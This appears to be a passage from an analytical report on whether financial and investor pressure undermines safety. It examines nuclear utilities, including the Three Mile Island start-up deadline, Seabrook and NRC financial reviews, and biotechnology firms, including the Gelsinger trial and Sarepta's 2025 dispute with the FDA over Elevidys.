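| Operating income as a multiple of interest owed | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Share price as a percentage of book value | 235% | 69% | 66% | 125% |
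| Long-term debt with one of the top two credit ratings | 89% | 49% | 37% | 40% |

Book value is the money shareholders have put into a company, including profits it has kept. In 1980 a utility with a book value of $20 a share could typically sell new shares for only about $13. Raising $100 million therefore took 7.6 million shares instead of the 5 million it would have taken at book value, which diluted existing owners.

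The owners of Seabrook, a two-reactor project in New Hampshire, originally expected to pay less than $2 billion for both reactors. They cancelled one in 1986, and the other was on course to cost about $5 billion. The lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, had 70% of its assets in the project. It finished the remaining reactor in July 1986 but still had no operating licence when it filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. It was the first investor-owned electric utility to go bankrupt since the Depression.

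Seabrook's licence was late mainly because Massachusetts, part of which lay within the plant's emergency zone, would not take part in evacuation planning. A safety condition kept a finished plant idle while its owner ran out of money, as people who stress law and control rights would expect. But in 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a utility's own emergency plan replace one that a state refused to help write. The plant received its full-power licence in 1990.

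### The charge against the owners of Three Mile Island

General Public Utilities (GPU) owned the second reactor at Three Mile Island through three subsidiaries, one of which, Metropolitan Edison, ran it. In 1969 GPU expected to open the reactor in 1973. It deliberately slowed construction in the mid-1970s because of financial problems. The reactor produced its first sustained chain reaction on 28 March 1978, and by then GPU aimed to open it at the end of May.

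On 23 April several relief valves on the steam system opened and failed to close, which cooled the reactor too quickly. GPU replaced the valves with a different design, and the reactor did not generate power again until 18 September. GPU declared it in commercial operation at 11 p.m. on 30 December. The accident happened three months later, on 28 March 1979.

Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, accused the owners of rushing the reactor into service to save $40 million in taxes, according to *Moving from a troubled past* (Liebler, 1979), a newspaper report published two weeks after the accident. By Nader's count, the reactor had stood idle for 195 of the 274 days of testing. It had accidentally shut itself down 12 times, and four of those shutdowns had set off the emergency cooling system. On 30 December operators stopped the turbine to repair a steam leak and restarted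 it at 2.15 p.m., less than nine hours before the owners declared the reactor in service. Public Citizen concluded that problems during testing had contributed to the accident. The company said it had no material available to confirm or deny the reports.

The number of idle days is weaker evidence of haste than it seems. The valve replacement accounted for about 148 of them, or roughly three-quarters, because GPU repaired the plant instead of running it with faulty parts. However, the long stoppage left little spare time to meet a year-end target that had been comfortable.

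### What the inquiry found about the December deadline

The tax benefit was smaller than Public Citizen thought. By opening the reactor in 1978, GPU received a refund of $23 million instead of paying $5.4 million, an apparent saving of about $28 million. But it could have claimed the same benefits in 1979, so it gained only the use of the money for a year. Rogovin and Frampton valued that at about $2.9 million, assuming 10% interest. GPU's yearly revenue was $1.3 billion.

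Electricity prices gave GPU another reason to finish the reactor in 1978. A state commission sets prices based on a utility's costs in a "test year". One GPU subsidiary, Pennsylvania Electric, had a pending case with a test year ending on 31 December 1978. If the reactor had opened in January, opponents could have argued for leaving its costs out of the new prices. Herman Dieckamp, GPU's president, later gave this as the reason 30 December mattered. On 26 January 1979, less than four weeks after the declaration, the commission allowed the subsidiary to collect an extra $64 million a year. The subsidiary's share of the reactor made up 13% of the assets on which it could now earn a return.

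The inquiry also looked for pressure from GPU's investors and lenders, and found little that depended on the December date. GPU needed about $537 million for construction and other capital costs in 1979, including about $156 million from new long-term bonds. An analyst at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's thought it would make no difference whether the reactor opened in December or as late as March. Moody's, another agency, would have seriously reviewed Metropolitan Edison's rating only if the delay had been indefinite. GPU's treasurer said the declaration made it harder to borrow for a while, because it ended the construction income that lenders counted.

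Investors still mattered indirectly, because GPU could raise new money on good terms only if its regulators approved higher prices, and it needed a working reactor to justify the increase. The delay also cost GPU about $7.4 million in 1978, because it had promised the reactor's power to a group of neighbouring utilities. GPU would have saved part of that by opening the reactor in any earlier month, so the penalty does not explain the December date.

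GPU did change its plans in ways that helped it finish on time. It had scheduled about 170 tests, of which the NRC required only about half, and it cancelled seven of the others. Managers explained that the first reactor on the site already supplied some of what the systems to be tested would provide, such as drinking water, and the inquiry found this plausible. The inquiry was more doubtful about GPU's decision to postpone a full-power run to prove that the reactor produced the energy its supplier had guaranteed. GPU's safety report to the NRC listed that test among those to complete before commercial operation, but GPU did not run it until February 1979. Running it first would apparently have pushed commercial operation past the end of 1978.

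GPU had not promised anyone the seven cancelled tests. The postponed test is harder to excuse, because GPU had told Pennsylvania's price regulator that it would declare the reactor open only after completing the test programme in its safety report. No law required that promise, and GPU could still decide what it meant. But the test mattered more to the supplier's contract than to safety, so the case shows that GPU loosened a promise under time pressure, not that it dropped a precaution.

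An NRC inspector described the testing as "a very aggressive pace", with staff working overtime, but the pace was not unusual for the industry. In an analysis of 62 US plants, utilities typically took about six months to go from the first chain reaction to commercial operation. GPU took nine months, or six without the three months the inquiry allowed for the valve problem.

Managers also gave mixed signals. Operating staff and contractors knew that opening in 1978 would benefit the company. In late December the chairman and president told Robert Arnold, the executive in charge, that he was under no pressure, and Arnold decided not to bring in extra workers over Christmas. The inquiry compared this late advice to the warnings against price-fixing that electrical industry managers received in the 1950s. On 29 December Arnold signed the final readiness report on behalf of two colleagues who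 were elsewhere, after consulting them by telephone.

| Issue | What Public Citizen charged | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The owners saved $40 million by opening in 1978 | They saved $28 million that year, but the lasting gain was about $2.9 million |
| Haste | The owners rushed the reactor into service for the money | They acted to finish in 1978 and relaxed some of their own standards, but broke no NRC requirement that the inquiry could find |
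| Accident | Problems in the test months contributed to it | The actions taken to meet the deadline had no connection with it that the inquiry could find |

The inquiry reached its third finding by tracing equipment and procedures. The steam valves that failed in April 1978 were not the valve that stuck open in the accident. The inquiry's wider conclusion was that it could not say the haste had made the reactor less safe, but this assumes that a plant meeting NRC rules is safe. Rogovin and Frampton wrote that the question was unanswerable for anyone who rejected that assumption. NRC inspectors also checked mostly paperwork, so both they and the inquiry might have missed an unrecorded shortcut.

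### What the presidential commission said

President Carter appointed a separate commission, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. *The Need For Change* (1979), its report, attributed the accident chiefly to people and organisations, because the equipment was good enough that the breakdown should have stayed minor. Operators, who had poor training and confusing instructions, mistakenly shut off the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's supplier had noticed the same mistake at another plant and asked for clearer instructions, but operators had received none by the time of the accident 13 months later.

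The engineer wrote that warning in early 1978, before anyone at GPU had reason to fear missing the year-end deadline, so the deadline cannot explain why nobody acted on the warning. A general reluctance to spend might still explain the poor training. The commission studied one plant for six months and did not examine the whole industry or judge whether the country should keep building reactors.

The commission's findings also undermine the assumption on which the Rogovin inquiry relied. The commission criticised the industry for treating compliance with NRC rules as proof of safety, and concluded that the rules were so complicated that they could make plants less safe. If so, GPU's clean record in the last months of 1978 is evidence that it followed the rules, but not that following them was enough to ensure safety.

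### Deadlines and price regulators at other plants

December openings like GPU's were common. Utilities had declared 25% of licensed US reactors open in a December, three times the share expected by chance. An executive of Toledo Edison, which owned the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, testified that the company had considered tax depreciation as well as the state of the plant when it chose the opening date. The pattern suggests that financial deadlines influenced when utilities opened their plants. It does not show that they skipped safety work, because a utility could also meet a December target by working longer hours or promptly declaring a finished plant open.

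Some price regulators also made caution expensive. Pennsylvania's commission refused to let GPU recover part of the cost of replacing the faulty steam valves. In Vermont, the owner of the Vermont Yankee reactor closed it voluntarily in 1976 after NRC staff asked for time to study a possible problem. Opponents argued that shareholders should pay for the replacement electricity because the NRC had not ordered the closure. The state board rejected the argument, but the dispute might have encouraged utilities to wait for an order.

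These cases support the view that law and control rights matter, but regulators could work against each other. A state commission could disallow spending beyond the NRC's minimum as "goldplating", which could discourage voluntary safety work that the NRC wanted. Rogovin and Frampton proposed that the NRC advise state commissions on whether disputed costs served safety.

### The regulator's response and the industry's own inspectors

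The inquiry recommended that the NRC set up an office to track utilities' finances and warn inspectors when a deadline was approaching. The NRC chose instead to inspect start-up tests more closely. According to its *Task IV.F*, it first promised that its staff would watch all tests on all shifts, but the procedure it later issued called for them to watch portions of tests on all shifts. This is a small example of a commitment weakening without any investor being involved.

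The NRC's staff also considered whether financial pressure made plants less safe. In 1981, after talking to price and tax regulators, they accepted that some pressure existed but judged its effect small. Utilities had to obey licence conditions, and any gain from taking risks was small compared with the cost of losing a plant and cleaning up after an accident. A new rule also required utilities to insure their plants against damage.

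The argument that owners with everything invested in one plant will protect it assumes that managers compare the two costs accurately. GPU's managers stood to lose a billion-dollar reactor, yet they left their operators unprepared for a stuck valve. The staff based their judgment on discussions and reasoning, not on a comparison of utilities' finances and safety records.

After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO regularly inspects plants, rates them against standards stricter than the NRC's, and shares safety data with the NRC, as GAO describes in *Nuclear Power* (2025). Utilities accepted this stricter inspector because they feared for their own plants, which supports the view that investors can strengthen safety. But INPO does not publish its ratings, so outside investors cannot use them directly to reward careful companies.

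### Checking whether applicants could afford their reactors

From 1956 the government reviewed the finances of every company that applied to build a commercial reactor. The company had to show that it had the money for construction, or "reasonable assurance" of obtaining it. Regulators later asked for similar evidence about running costs from companies seeking operating licences. The NRC and its predecessor reviewed more than 200 applications from electric utilities and never found an applicant financially unqualified.

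The Seabrook case shows how little assurance the review provided. Opponents challenged the owners' finances, and the licensing hearings on that issue took six days, with ten expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of transcript. An appeal panel approved the permits by two votes to one. The dissenting member warned that financial pressure could affect "day-to-day decision-making in insidious fashion", leading to less testing or poorer materials. The NRC's commissioners approved the permits in January 1978, explaining that reasonable assurance did not mean near certainty, and ten years later the lead owner was bankrupt.

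The commissioners asked in the same decision whether the reviews were worthwhile. In 1982 the NRC dropped them for electric utilities, arguing that price regulation would provide enough money for safe construction and operation and that inspectors would catch unsafe work. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the NRC had not justified the change. Later that year the NRC restored the review for construction permits but exempted regulated utilities that wanted operating licences. The court upheld this version in 1986.

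Under both versions of the rule, the NRC considered owners' finances only for their effect on safety. An owner in financial trouble could keep its licence unless there was evidence of a problem that could harm the public. The NRC sometimes wrote to struggling utilities to express concern, and in 1987 it began requiring licence holders to report bankruptcy proceedings.

### The 1988 test and its limits

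The legal dispute left open whether a utility's finances when it received its construction permit predicted how safely it later ran the plant. The NRC commissioned Hendrickson and colleagues to study the question, and they examined reactors belonging to more than 40 investor-owned utilities.

The study used five measures of a utility's financial health: its bond rating, the number of times its income covered its interest, its debt relative to assets, its debt relative to shareholders' equity, and its return on equity. For safety, it used the scores from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) that NRC staff gave each plant between 1979 and 1986 for operations, maintenance, equipment testing and quality control. It averaged the scores over the whole period because a single year's finances could not explain year-to-year changes in safety.

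| Financial measure at the construction permit | Correlation with later safety score | What a link would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Bond rating (higher is stronger) | 0.05 | Negative |
| Interest coverage | 0.00 | Negative |
| Debt relative to assets | −0.17 | Positive |
| Debt relative to equity | 0.04 | Positive |
| Return on equity | 0.05 | Negative |

A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. None of the five correlations was statistically significant and, contrary to expectation, the largest showed slightly better safety scores at more indebted utilities. The researchers got the same result when they tried other statistical approaches and allowed for plants' age, size and type.

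With roughly 60 plants or sites, only a correlation of about 0.25 or more in either direction would have stood out from chance, so the study could have missed a weaker link. Most plants scored close to 2, which left little variation for finances to explain. Hendrickson and colleagues warned that management, training and maintenance might hide a small real effect.

The sample also included few weak companies. None had a Moody's bond rating below Ba when it received its permit, and the lowest ratings the researchers listed for particular plants were Baa, one step higher. The sample covered only reactors with operating licences, which excluded projects that utilities had abandoned when money ran out, as well as Seabrook, which had no licence yet. It also left out the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, although it included the undamaged one next to it. The study therefore compares fairly strong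 applicants that finished their reactors, and it cannot show what an owner in severe financial trouble would do.

A utility typically took about eight years to get from the permit to loading fuel, and some of the permits dated from the 1960s, so the study often compared a utility's finances at the time of the permit with its safety more than a decade later. Utilities' finances changed a great deal in that time. The study is therefore good evidence that a single financial check before construction does little to predict later safety, but much weaker evidence that a utility short of money today runs its plant as safely as a rich one.

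A 1984 study by the consulting firm National Economic Research Associates, submitted to the NRC by a law firm that supported ending the reviews, found no significant link between a utility's financial strength and its spending on operation and maintenance in the same year. It argued that utilities had better ways to save money than risking a long shutdown. But spending is a poor measure of safety. When Hendrickson and colleagues plotted plants' maintenance costs against their safety scores, they saw little relationship.

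Counts of rule violations depend partly on who inspects the plant. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein found that NRC inspectors varied considerably in how many violations they detected. Some plants may therefore look safer because their inspectors missed more. This adds noise to any study that uses violations and makes it harder to detect any real effect of a utility's finances on safety.

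### Plants that lost their guaranteed prices

In the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold many reactors to independent companies. Unlike the utilities, the new owners could not rely on a state commission to let them recover their costs. In a 2001 study for the NRC, a team led by Vicki Bier drew on the experience of deregulated airlines and railways, and of British reactors, to examine the likely effects. They concluded that competition need not make an industry less safe, but that staff cuts and reorganisations could create problems during the transition.

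The sales allowed a better test than the 1988 study because some reactors changed owners and could be compared with similar ones that did not. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) made this comparison using records such as fires, unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures, while the reactors generated more electricity. An independent owner earns nothing while its reactor is off, so it has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, which are also a safety concern.

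This is the strongest evidence from the nuclear industry against the idea that market pressure generally makes plants less safe. It does not isolate the effect of depending on investors, because the buyers were often companies that ran many reactors and may have managed them better. Like the injury studies, it also measures fairly common problems, so a plant's record may not reflect its risk of a meltdown.

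In 2001 the NRC asked owners of reactors that were likely to have cracks in their lids to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse reactor, wanted to wait for its next refuelling stop, and the NRC agreed to a delay until mid-February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of closing early. A shutdown is expensive even for an owner with plenty of cash, so the case is stronger evidence that the cost of shutting down can affect safety decisions than that a shortage of money can. It also shows that a regulator with the power to refuse a delay may share the company's concern about cost.

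### How the regulator uses financial information now

The NRC still reviews finances when it issues or transfers a licence, and checks that each owner has set aside enough money to dismantle its plant. It presumes that electric utilities with regulated prices are financially qualified. An independent company applying to operate a reactor must estimate its running costs for the first five years and show where the money will come from. After that, the NRC does not routinely collect financial information, but it can ask for it if news about an owner raises concern. The NRC therefore has no real equivalent of the finance office that the Rogovin inquiry wanted.

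Officials at the NRC and INPO told GAO that they would see the effects if a plant skimped on safety equipment. Each plant reports unplanned shutdowns, workers' radiation exposure and other measures every quarter, and every site has full-time inspectors. In June 2025 the NRC had 91 of the 94 operating reactors in its best performance category and the other three in the second-best. These results are good evidence about routine operation but less reassuring about rare failures.

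The industry now includes financially weak owners. Four of the 23 companies whose credit ratings GAO listed had ratings below investment grade from at least two of the three main agencies. A new version of the 1988 test could therefore compare strong and weak owners. But nearly every reactor is in the top safety category, so the test would probably find little difference unless it used more detailed records.

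Financial pressure is now easier to see in closures. Since 2013 owners have shut 13 US reactors, eight of them in competitive markets and one in a market that mixed competition with regulated prices. About a third of the reactors still running are in competitive markets. Tax credits and state subsidies helped keep others open. Closing a plant removes the risk of a reactor accident there, so an owner that closes an unprofitable plant may do less harm than one that keeps it open by cutting maintenance. The owner can close the plant safely only because it had to set aside money for dismantling while the plant was earning.

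### What the new reactor companies want

Utilities once relied on customers to repay the cost of a reactor, but several newer projects rely on technology companies that need electricity for data centres. In 2024 and 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and Meta signed agreements to buy nuclear power or support new reactors. Microsoft's 20-year contract supports the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one damaged in 1979. The expected income from such contracts makes it easier to raise money. But if the buyer pays only for electricity it receives, the owner has another reason to start the reactor on time.

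Start-ups funded by venture capital have also tried to shorten the wait for permission. In December 2024 Last Energy, which designs small reactors, joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC. They argued that the law does not require small, low-risk reactors to have the same federal licences as large ones. Valar Atomics, another start-up, joined the case in 2025. A company that runs out of cash in two years has more to gain from such a change than a utility whose customers will eventually pay, which fits the argument about the cost of delay. But the company may also think the rules are excessive for a small reactor, and we can't separate the two motives from the lawsuit alone.

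The government has also been pressing for speed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The Department of Energy then started a programme to let companies build test reactors under its own authority instead of the NRC's, aiming to have three running by 4 July 2026. Last Energy and Valar both took part. Because the government set the July deadline, any haste in meeting it would not by itself show that investors had weakened safety.

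New companies may also face lighter checks on their finances. In 2014 the NRC's commissioners approved work on a rule that would have let independent reactor owners submit less detailed financial plans and required them only to "appear" to be financially qualified. The NRC abandoned that effort in 2022 and moved the question into its rules for advanced reactors, which it was still writing in September 2025, according to GAO. The 1988 study gives little support for relaxing the standard for start-ups, because it covered established utilities with solid credit ratings. A start-up with no customers and limited cash is much closer to the weak applicant that the study could not assess.

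## Biotechnology firms: investor deadlines and the rules for testing drugs

Start-ups with no customers and limited cash are unusual among reactor owners but normal in biotechnology. Biotechnology firms often depend on investors' money for years, and they test their products on volunteers before anyone knows whether they work. Regulators can stop a drug trial, so the industry helps show whether investors' deadlines make companies less safe even when a regulator controls each step. In the industry's first years, though, no federal regulator could stop work in private firms' laboratories.

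### Research limits that did not bind companies

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some of these experiments until they understood the dangers. The request had no legal force, but scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, issued guidelines that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments.

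A university that broke the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research could lose its NIH grants, but private companies usually had no such grants. Genentech, founded in 1976 with venture capital, said it followed the guidelines anyway. Congress considered bills to make them binding on industry but passed none.

Genentech's promise was easier to keep than it might have been. The company planned to make human insulin in bacteria using genes that its scientists and partners assembled chemically, and NIH required lighter precautions for synthetic genes than for genes copied from human cells. A rival team from Harvard worked with copied genes and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech announced its success in September 1978. No federal inspector checked the company's laboratories, so the evidence that it complied comes mainly from the company and its scientists.

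Competition also made the guidelines harder to follow in publicly funded laboratories. In March 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that it had broken them by cloning the rat insulin gene in a carrier that NIH had only provisionally approved. The team was racing other laboratories but had no funding round to prepare for.

The guidelines also reached companies through patents. Stanford University had applied in November 1974 for a patent on the basic technique, and NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) reviewed whether universities should hold such patents. In March 1978 NIH's director told Stanford that universities could, provided that their licences required companies to meet the guidelines' containment standards. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1977 by making the guidelines binding on everyone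 in the city. The biotechnology company Biogen still opened there a few years later.

An editorial held by the National Library of Medicine praised the guidelines and wished that nuclear engineers had shown "similar caution and sense of public responsibility". However, the episode is weak evidence about investors. Genentech had reasons to comply that were unrelated to raising money, since a well-publicised breach might have revived the bills in Congress. NIH also relaxed the guidelines quickly in the early 1980s, when the feared hazards did not appear, so companies never had to keep an expensive promise for long.

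### How trial results set the price of the next round

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send its laboratory data and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the FDA can stop it at any time by imposing a clinical hold.

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Next large expense |
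|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Phase 2 |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Phase 3 |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and what are the side effects? | Several hundred to several thousand | Application for approval, manufacturing and sales |

Most drugs fail in development. In data analysed by Conter and Ion (2025), 20.8% of drugs that entered Phase 1 won approval. Measured from the laboratory stage before human trials, the approval rate was 8.3% overall and 3.7% for cancer drugs. Lo and Thakor (2022) describe the large investments, long waits and uncertain payoffs as a major challenge in developing new treatments.

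Suppose a company's only drug would be worth $1 billion if the FDA approved it. Before Phase 2, the drug has a 15% chance of approval, so it is worth $150 million, ignoring the cost of the trials. Phase 2 has a 30% chance of a good result, which would raise the chance of approval to 50% and the drug's value to $500 million. A bad result would make the drug worthless. The company needs $100 million for Phase 3. If it raises the money by selling shares before the Phase 2 result, the new investors will own 40% of the company. If it sells the shares after a good result, they will own about 17%.

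Companies therefore try to raise enough in each round to reach the next trial result, and they must get that result before the money runs out. A pause to investigate a side effect can use up the money first. Managers could save time by treating several volunteers at once instead of waiting to see how the first one fares, or by raising the dose in bigger steps. The FDA reviews these plans in advance and can refuse dangerous ones.

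The FDA does not normally ask whether a company can afford to finish a trial, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks independent reactor owners about their running costs. The FDA also does not make companies set money aside for later duties, even though it recommends that developers of some gene therapies follow their patients for up to 15 years, longer than many biotechnology firms survive.

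### Small firms that keep going with weak drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, examined 235 cancer drugs that listed companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established companies with smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The smaller companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase 1 to Phase 2, but their drugs had much less promising Phase 2 results and were less likely to reach Phase 3 or win approval.

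The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which is evidence against the view that a shortage of money causes bad decisions. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute the pattern to a conflict between managers and shareholders. Managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it because they have no other to move on to.

A company's cash reserves can determine whether it tests a drug with poor prospects. Suppose a disappointing Phase 2 result leaves a drug with a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion, and Phase 3 costs $100 million. The trial would return $50 million on average, half its cost, so shareholders would rather stop. The managers, who would lose their jobs if the company closed, might prefer three more years of work and a small chance of success. They can go ahead if the company has $100 million in the bank, but if it has only $20 million, they must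 first persuade investors, who will probably refuse.

Having to return to investors for more money can therefore protect patients from a trial that is unlikely to help them. The FDA protects them less from such trials. It can block a trial that exposes volunteers to unreasonable risk or has a clearly flawed design, but a fairly safe drug can still be unlikely to work.

Guedj and Scharfstein measured drugs' progress, not harm to volunteers. Investors also did not distribute cash at random, and may have given the most to the firms with the most exaggerated claims. Comparisons between small and large firms also depend on which drugs each chose to test. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2009) uses a model of more than 3,000 drug projects to adjust for that choice and for differences in the scale and range of firms' research.

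### Deals made when share markets are cold

A biotechnology company that cannot sell shares on good terms can instead form an alliance with a large drug company, which pays for research in return for rights to the product. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, studied 200 of these agreements from 1980 to 1995. Small firms seemed to rely on them more when the stock market was supplying little money. Agreements from those periods that gave the large partner most of the control were significantly less successful than other alliances. The two sides were also more likely to renegotiate them if the market later improved.

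The renegotiations suggest that the small firms had given up control because they needed money, not because the arrangement suited the project. A firm in that position may lose the power to decide when to pause a trial. This could help or harm patients. Guedj and Scharfstein's results suggest that an established partner would be readier to abandon a weak drug, but a partner with many other projects may also give the small firm's project less attention.

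Larger companies also face pressure from the stock market. Mace (2023), in *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, found that short-term falls in the market caused listed drug companies to abandon early-stage projects. Some of those drugs may have been worth developing further, and their loss to future patients would not appear in any safety record.

Investors' impatience might also explain why companies avoid long trials. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, found that private cancer research is skewed towards late-stage disease, where patients die sooner and trials finish faster. When they wrote, regulators had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, none of them for lung cancer. But patents could also explain this pattern, because they last for a fixed term and companies usually apply before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves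 fewer years of protected sales. Even a company with perfectly patient investors would therefore have a reason to prefer short trials.

As one remedy, Budish and colleagues consider judging a drug by a surrogate endpoint (an early sign such as a blood test result or tumour size) instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. This shortens the trial, but the drug may improve the sign without helping the patient.

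### Jesse Gelsinger and the ownership of Genovo

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disease that he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he joined a Phase 1 trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which was testing the safety of a virus that carried a working copy of his faulty gene. He died on 17 September, four days after doctors injected him with the virus.

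James Wilson, who led the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and was the trial's sponsor, had helped found Genovo in 1992. The company had the rights to market his gene-transfer discoveries, as Steinbrook explains in a textbook chapter on the case. By 1999 it was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family held 30% of Genovo's shares, all nonvoting, and the university held 3.2%. A university committee had reviewed and approved the arrangement. University documents from that time implied that Wilson's stake was worth about $28.5 million to $33 million. The Wall Street Journal put it at $13.5 million when another company bought Genovo in 2000, and Wilson says he made far less.

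The US government alleged that the researchers had made false statements between July 1998 and September 1999. It said that the trial had caused side effects serious enough to stop it, and that the researchers had misrepresented these effects in reports to regulators and had not fully warned volunteers. According to the magazine Distillations, researchers had not told Gelsinger about earlier patients' side effects or about two monkeys that died after high doses of similar viruses.

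In 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, which employed one of the investigators, agreed to pay $514,622, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The two payments together equaled about a quarter of what Genovo had been giving the institute each year. The investigators also accepted restrictions on their clinical research. None of the parties admitted the allegations, and all maintained that they had acted lawfully and appropriately, according to the Penn Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*.

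Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial and said nobody could have predicted such a severe reaction. Gelsinger's father disagreed. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he wrote that the researchers were not bad people but "men blinded by ambition and greed", and that their own data should have made them stop.

The case gives little direct evidence about investors' deadlines, though it is often told as one of financial corruption. The government's allegations concerned false statements and did not depend on proving a financial motive. Wilson's shares would have gained value if the technology succeeded, but scientists without shares also gain fame from being first, and Paul Gelsinger blamed ambition as well as greed. Genovo's money did give the university a conflict of interest, because the university was responsible for protecting volunteers and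 also owned part of the company.

The FDA relied on the researchers to report side effects in the trial and could not act on any they left out. The government alleged that they did leave some out. The agency inspected the institute after Gelsinger's death and suspended its human research in January 2000.

### Sarepta's refusal and reversal

Sarepta Therapeutics, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells a gene therapy called Elevidys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk. The approval relied on a surrogate endpoint, the amount of a shortened muscle protein that patients produced. FDA reviewers had raised concerns about safety and effectiveness, and outside advisers had backed approval only narrowly. Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy's *Should FDA Grant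 Accelerated Approval to Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy?* (2023) agreed with the reviewers. The FDA nevertheless widened the approval in June 2024 to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

Sarepta's shares rose above $160 that month. The company had lost money for most of its history but became profitable in 2024 because of Elevidys. Its finances then worsened as patients died.

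| 2025 | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sarepta reports the first death from liver failure after Elevidys | Elevidys sales are $375 million in the first quarter |
| June | After a second death, it stops shipments to patients who cannot walk | Elevidys sales are $282 million in the second quarter |
| 3 July | It tells the FDA, but not the public, that a man in another gene-therapy trial has died | It has about $850 million in cash and owes $1.15 billion in September 2027 |
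| 16 July | It accepts a prominent warning on Elevidys's label | It announces about 500 job cuts, and its shares rise by as much as 40% |
| 17–18 July | The press reports the third death, and the FDA asks Sarepta to stop all shipments; it declines | Its shares fall sharply |
| 21–22 July | It agrees to pause all US shipments | Its shares drop below $13 |
| 28 July | It resumes shipments to patients who can walk, with the FDA's support | It has lost about a week of US shipments |
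| 14 November | The FDA limits approval to patients who can walk | Elevidys sales had fallen to $131.5 million in the third quarter |

Sarepta (2025) gave medical reasons for refusing the FDA's request. The third patient to die was a man with a different disease who had received a different product at a different dose. Both Elevidys patients who died had lost the ability to walk. The company saw no new danger for patients who could still walk, and said their families had a compelling need for the treatment. The FDA pointed out that both products used the same type of virus to deliver the gene and that all three patients appeared to have died of acute liver failure.

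Three days later Sarepta gave in. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said in the company's announcement that it had to pause to keep a "productive and positive working relationship" with the FDA, and did not say that the evidence had changed.

Critics were angrier about the silence over the third death. On 16 July Ingram had told investors that Sarepta was shelving most of its gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, without mentioning that a man with the disease had died. Ingram later said the death was neither material nor central to that call. Courtney Rice, a consultant, said in BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* that the company had withheld the news from patients and that this was unfair whether or not it was legal. The investment bank BMO Capital Markets surveyed investors after these events, and about 85% rated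 management's credibility at 2 or less out of 10.

### Did Sarepta's debts influence its decisions?

Debt influenced the July restructuring. Sarepta said the cuts would help it repay its 2027 debt and keep access to a $600 million credit line. It had also committed to paying manufacturers $626 million, almost three-quarters of its cash, in the second half of 2025 whether or not it sold the drug, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta, with $1B in debts due in 2027, weighs efficiency measures*.

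Sarepta therefore had a strong reason to keep selling Elevidys. It expected the drug to bring in at least $500 million a year, or about $1.1 billion before the debt fell due. At the second quarter's rate, a one-week halt would cost only about $22 million in sales, but Sarepta could not know that a halt would be short. An analyst at Leerink Partners warned that the company would need sizable further cuts to survive if Elevidys left the market, BioPharma Dive reported.

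This evidence doesn't prove that money caused the refusal, and a company with no debt might also have refused. Sarepta's medical argument was defensible, since the FDA let shipments to walking patients resume within ten days of its request and kept them eligible in the final label. Several analysts thought the agency had reacted to headlines, because it had known about the third death for two weeks. The decision not to mention the death is harder to explain on medical grounds, and it came on a day when Sarepta was trying to reassure investors, but it is consistent with both Ingram's explanation and a wish to protect the share price.

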